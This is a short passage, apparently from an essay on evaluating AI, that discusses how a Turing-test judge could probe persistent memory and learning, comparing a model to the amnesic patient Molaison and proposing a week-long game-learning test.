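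To test persistent memory, the judge would have to come back days later and ask about the first conversation, much as in the storage test in *A Definition of AGI*. A model without saved notes or the old transcript would fail, but so would Molaison, so the result would be good evidence about memory but not about intelligence. If the software kept the transcript, the model could answer easily. The judge could then test something harder to look up, for example by teaching both witnesses an unfamiliar game, letting them practise for a week and seeing which had improved.
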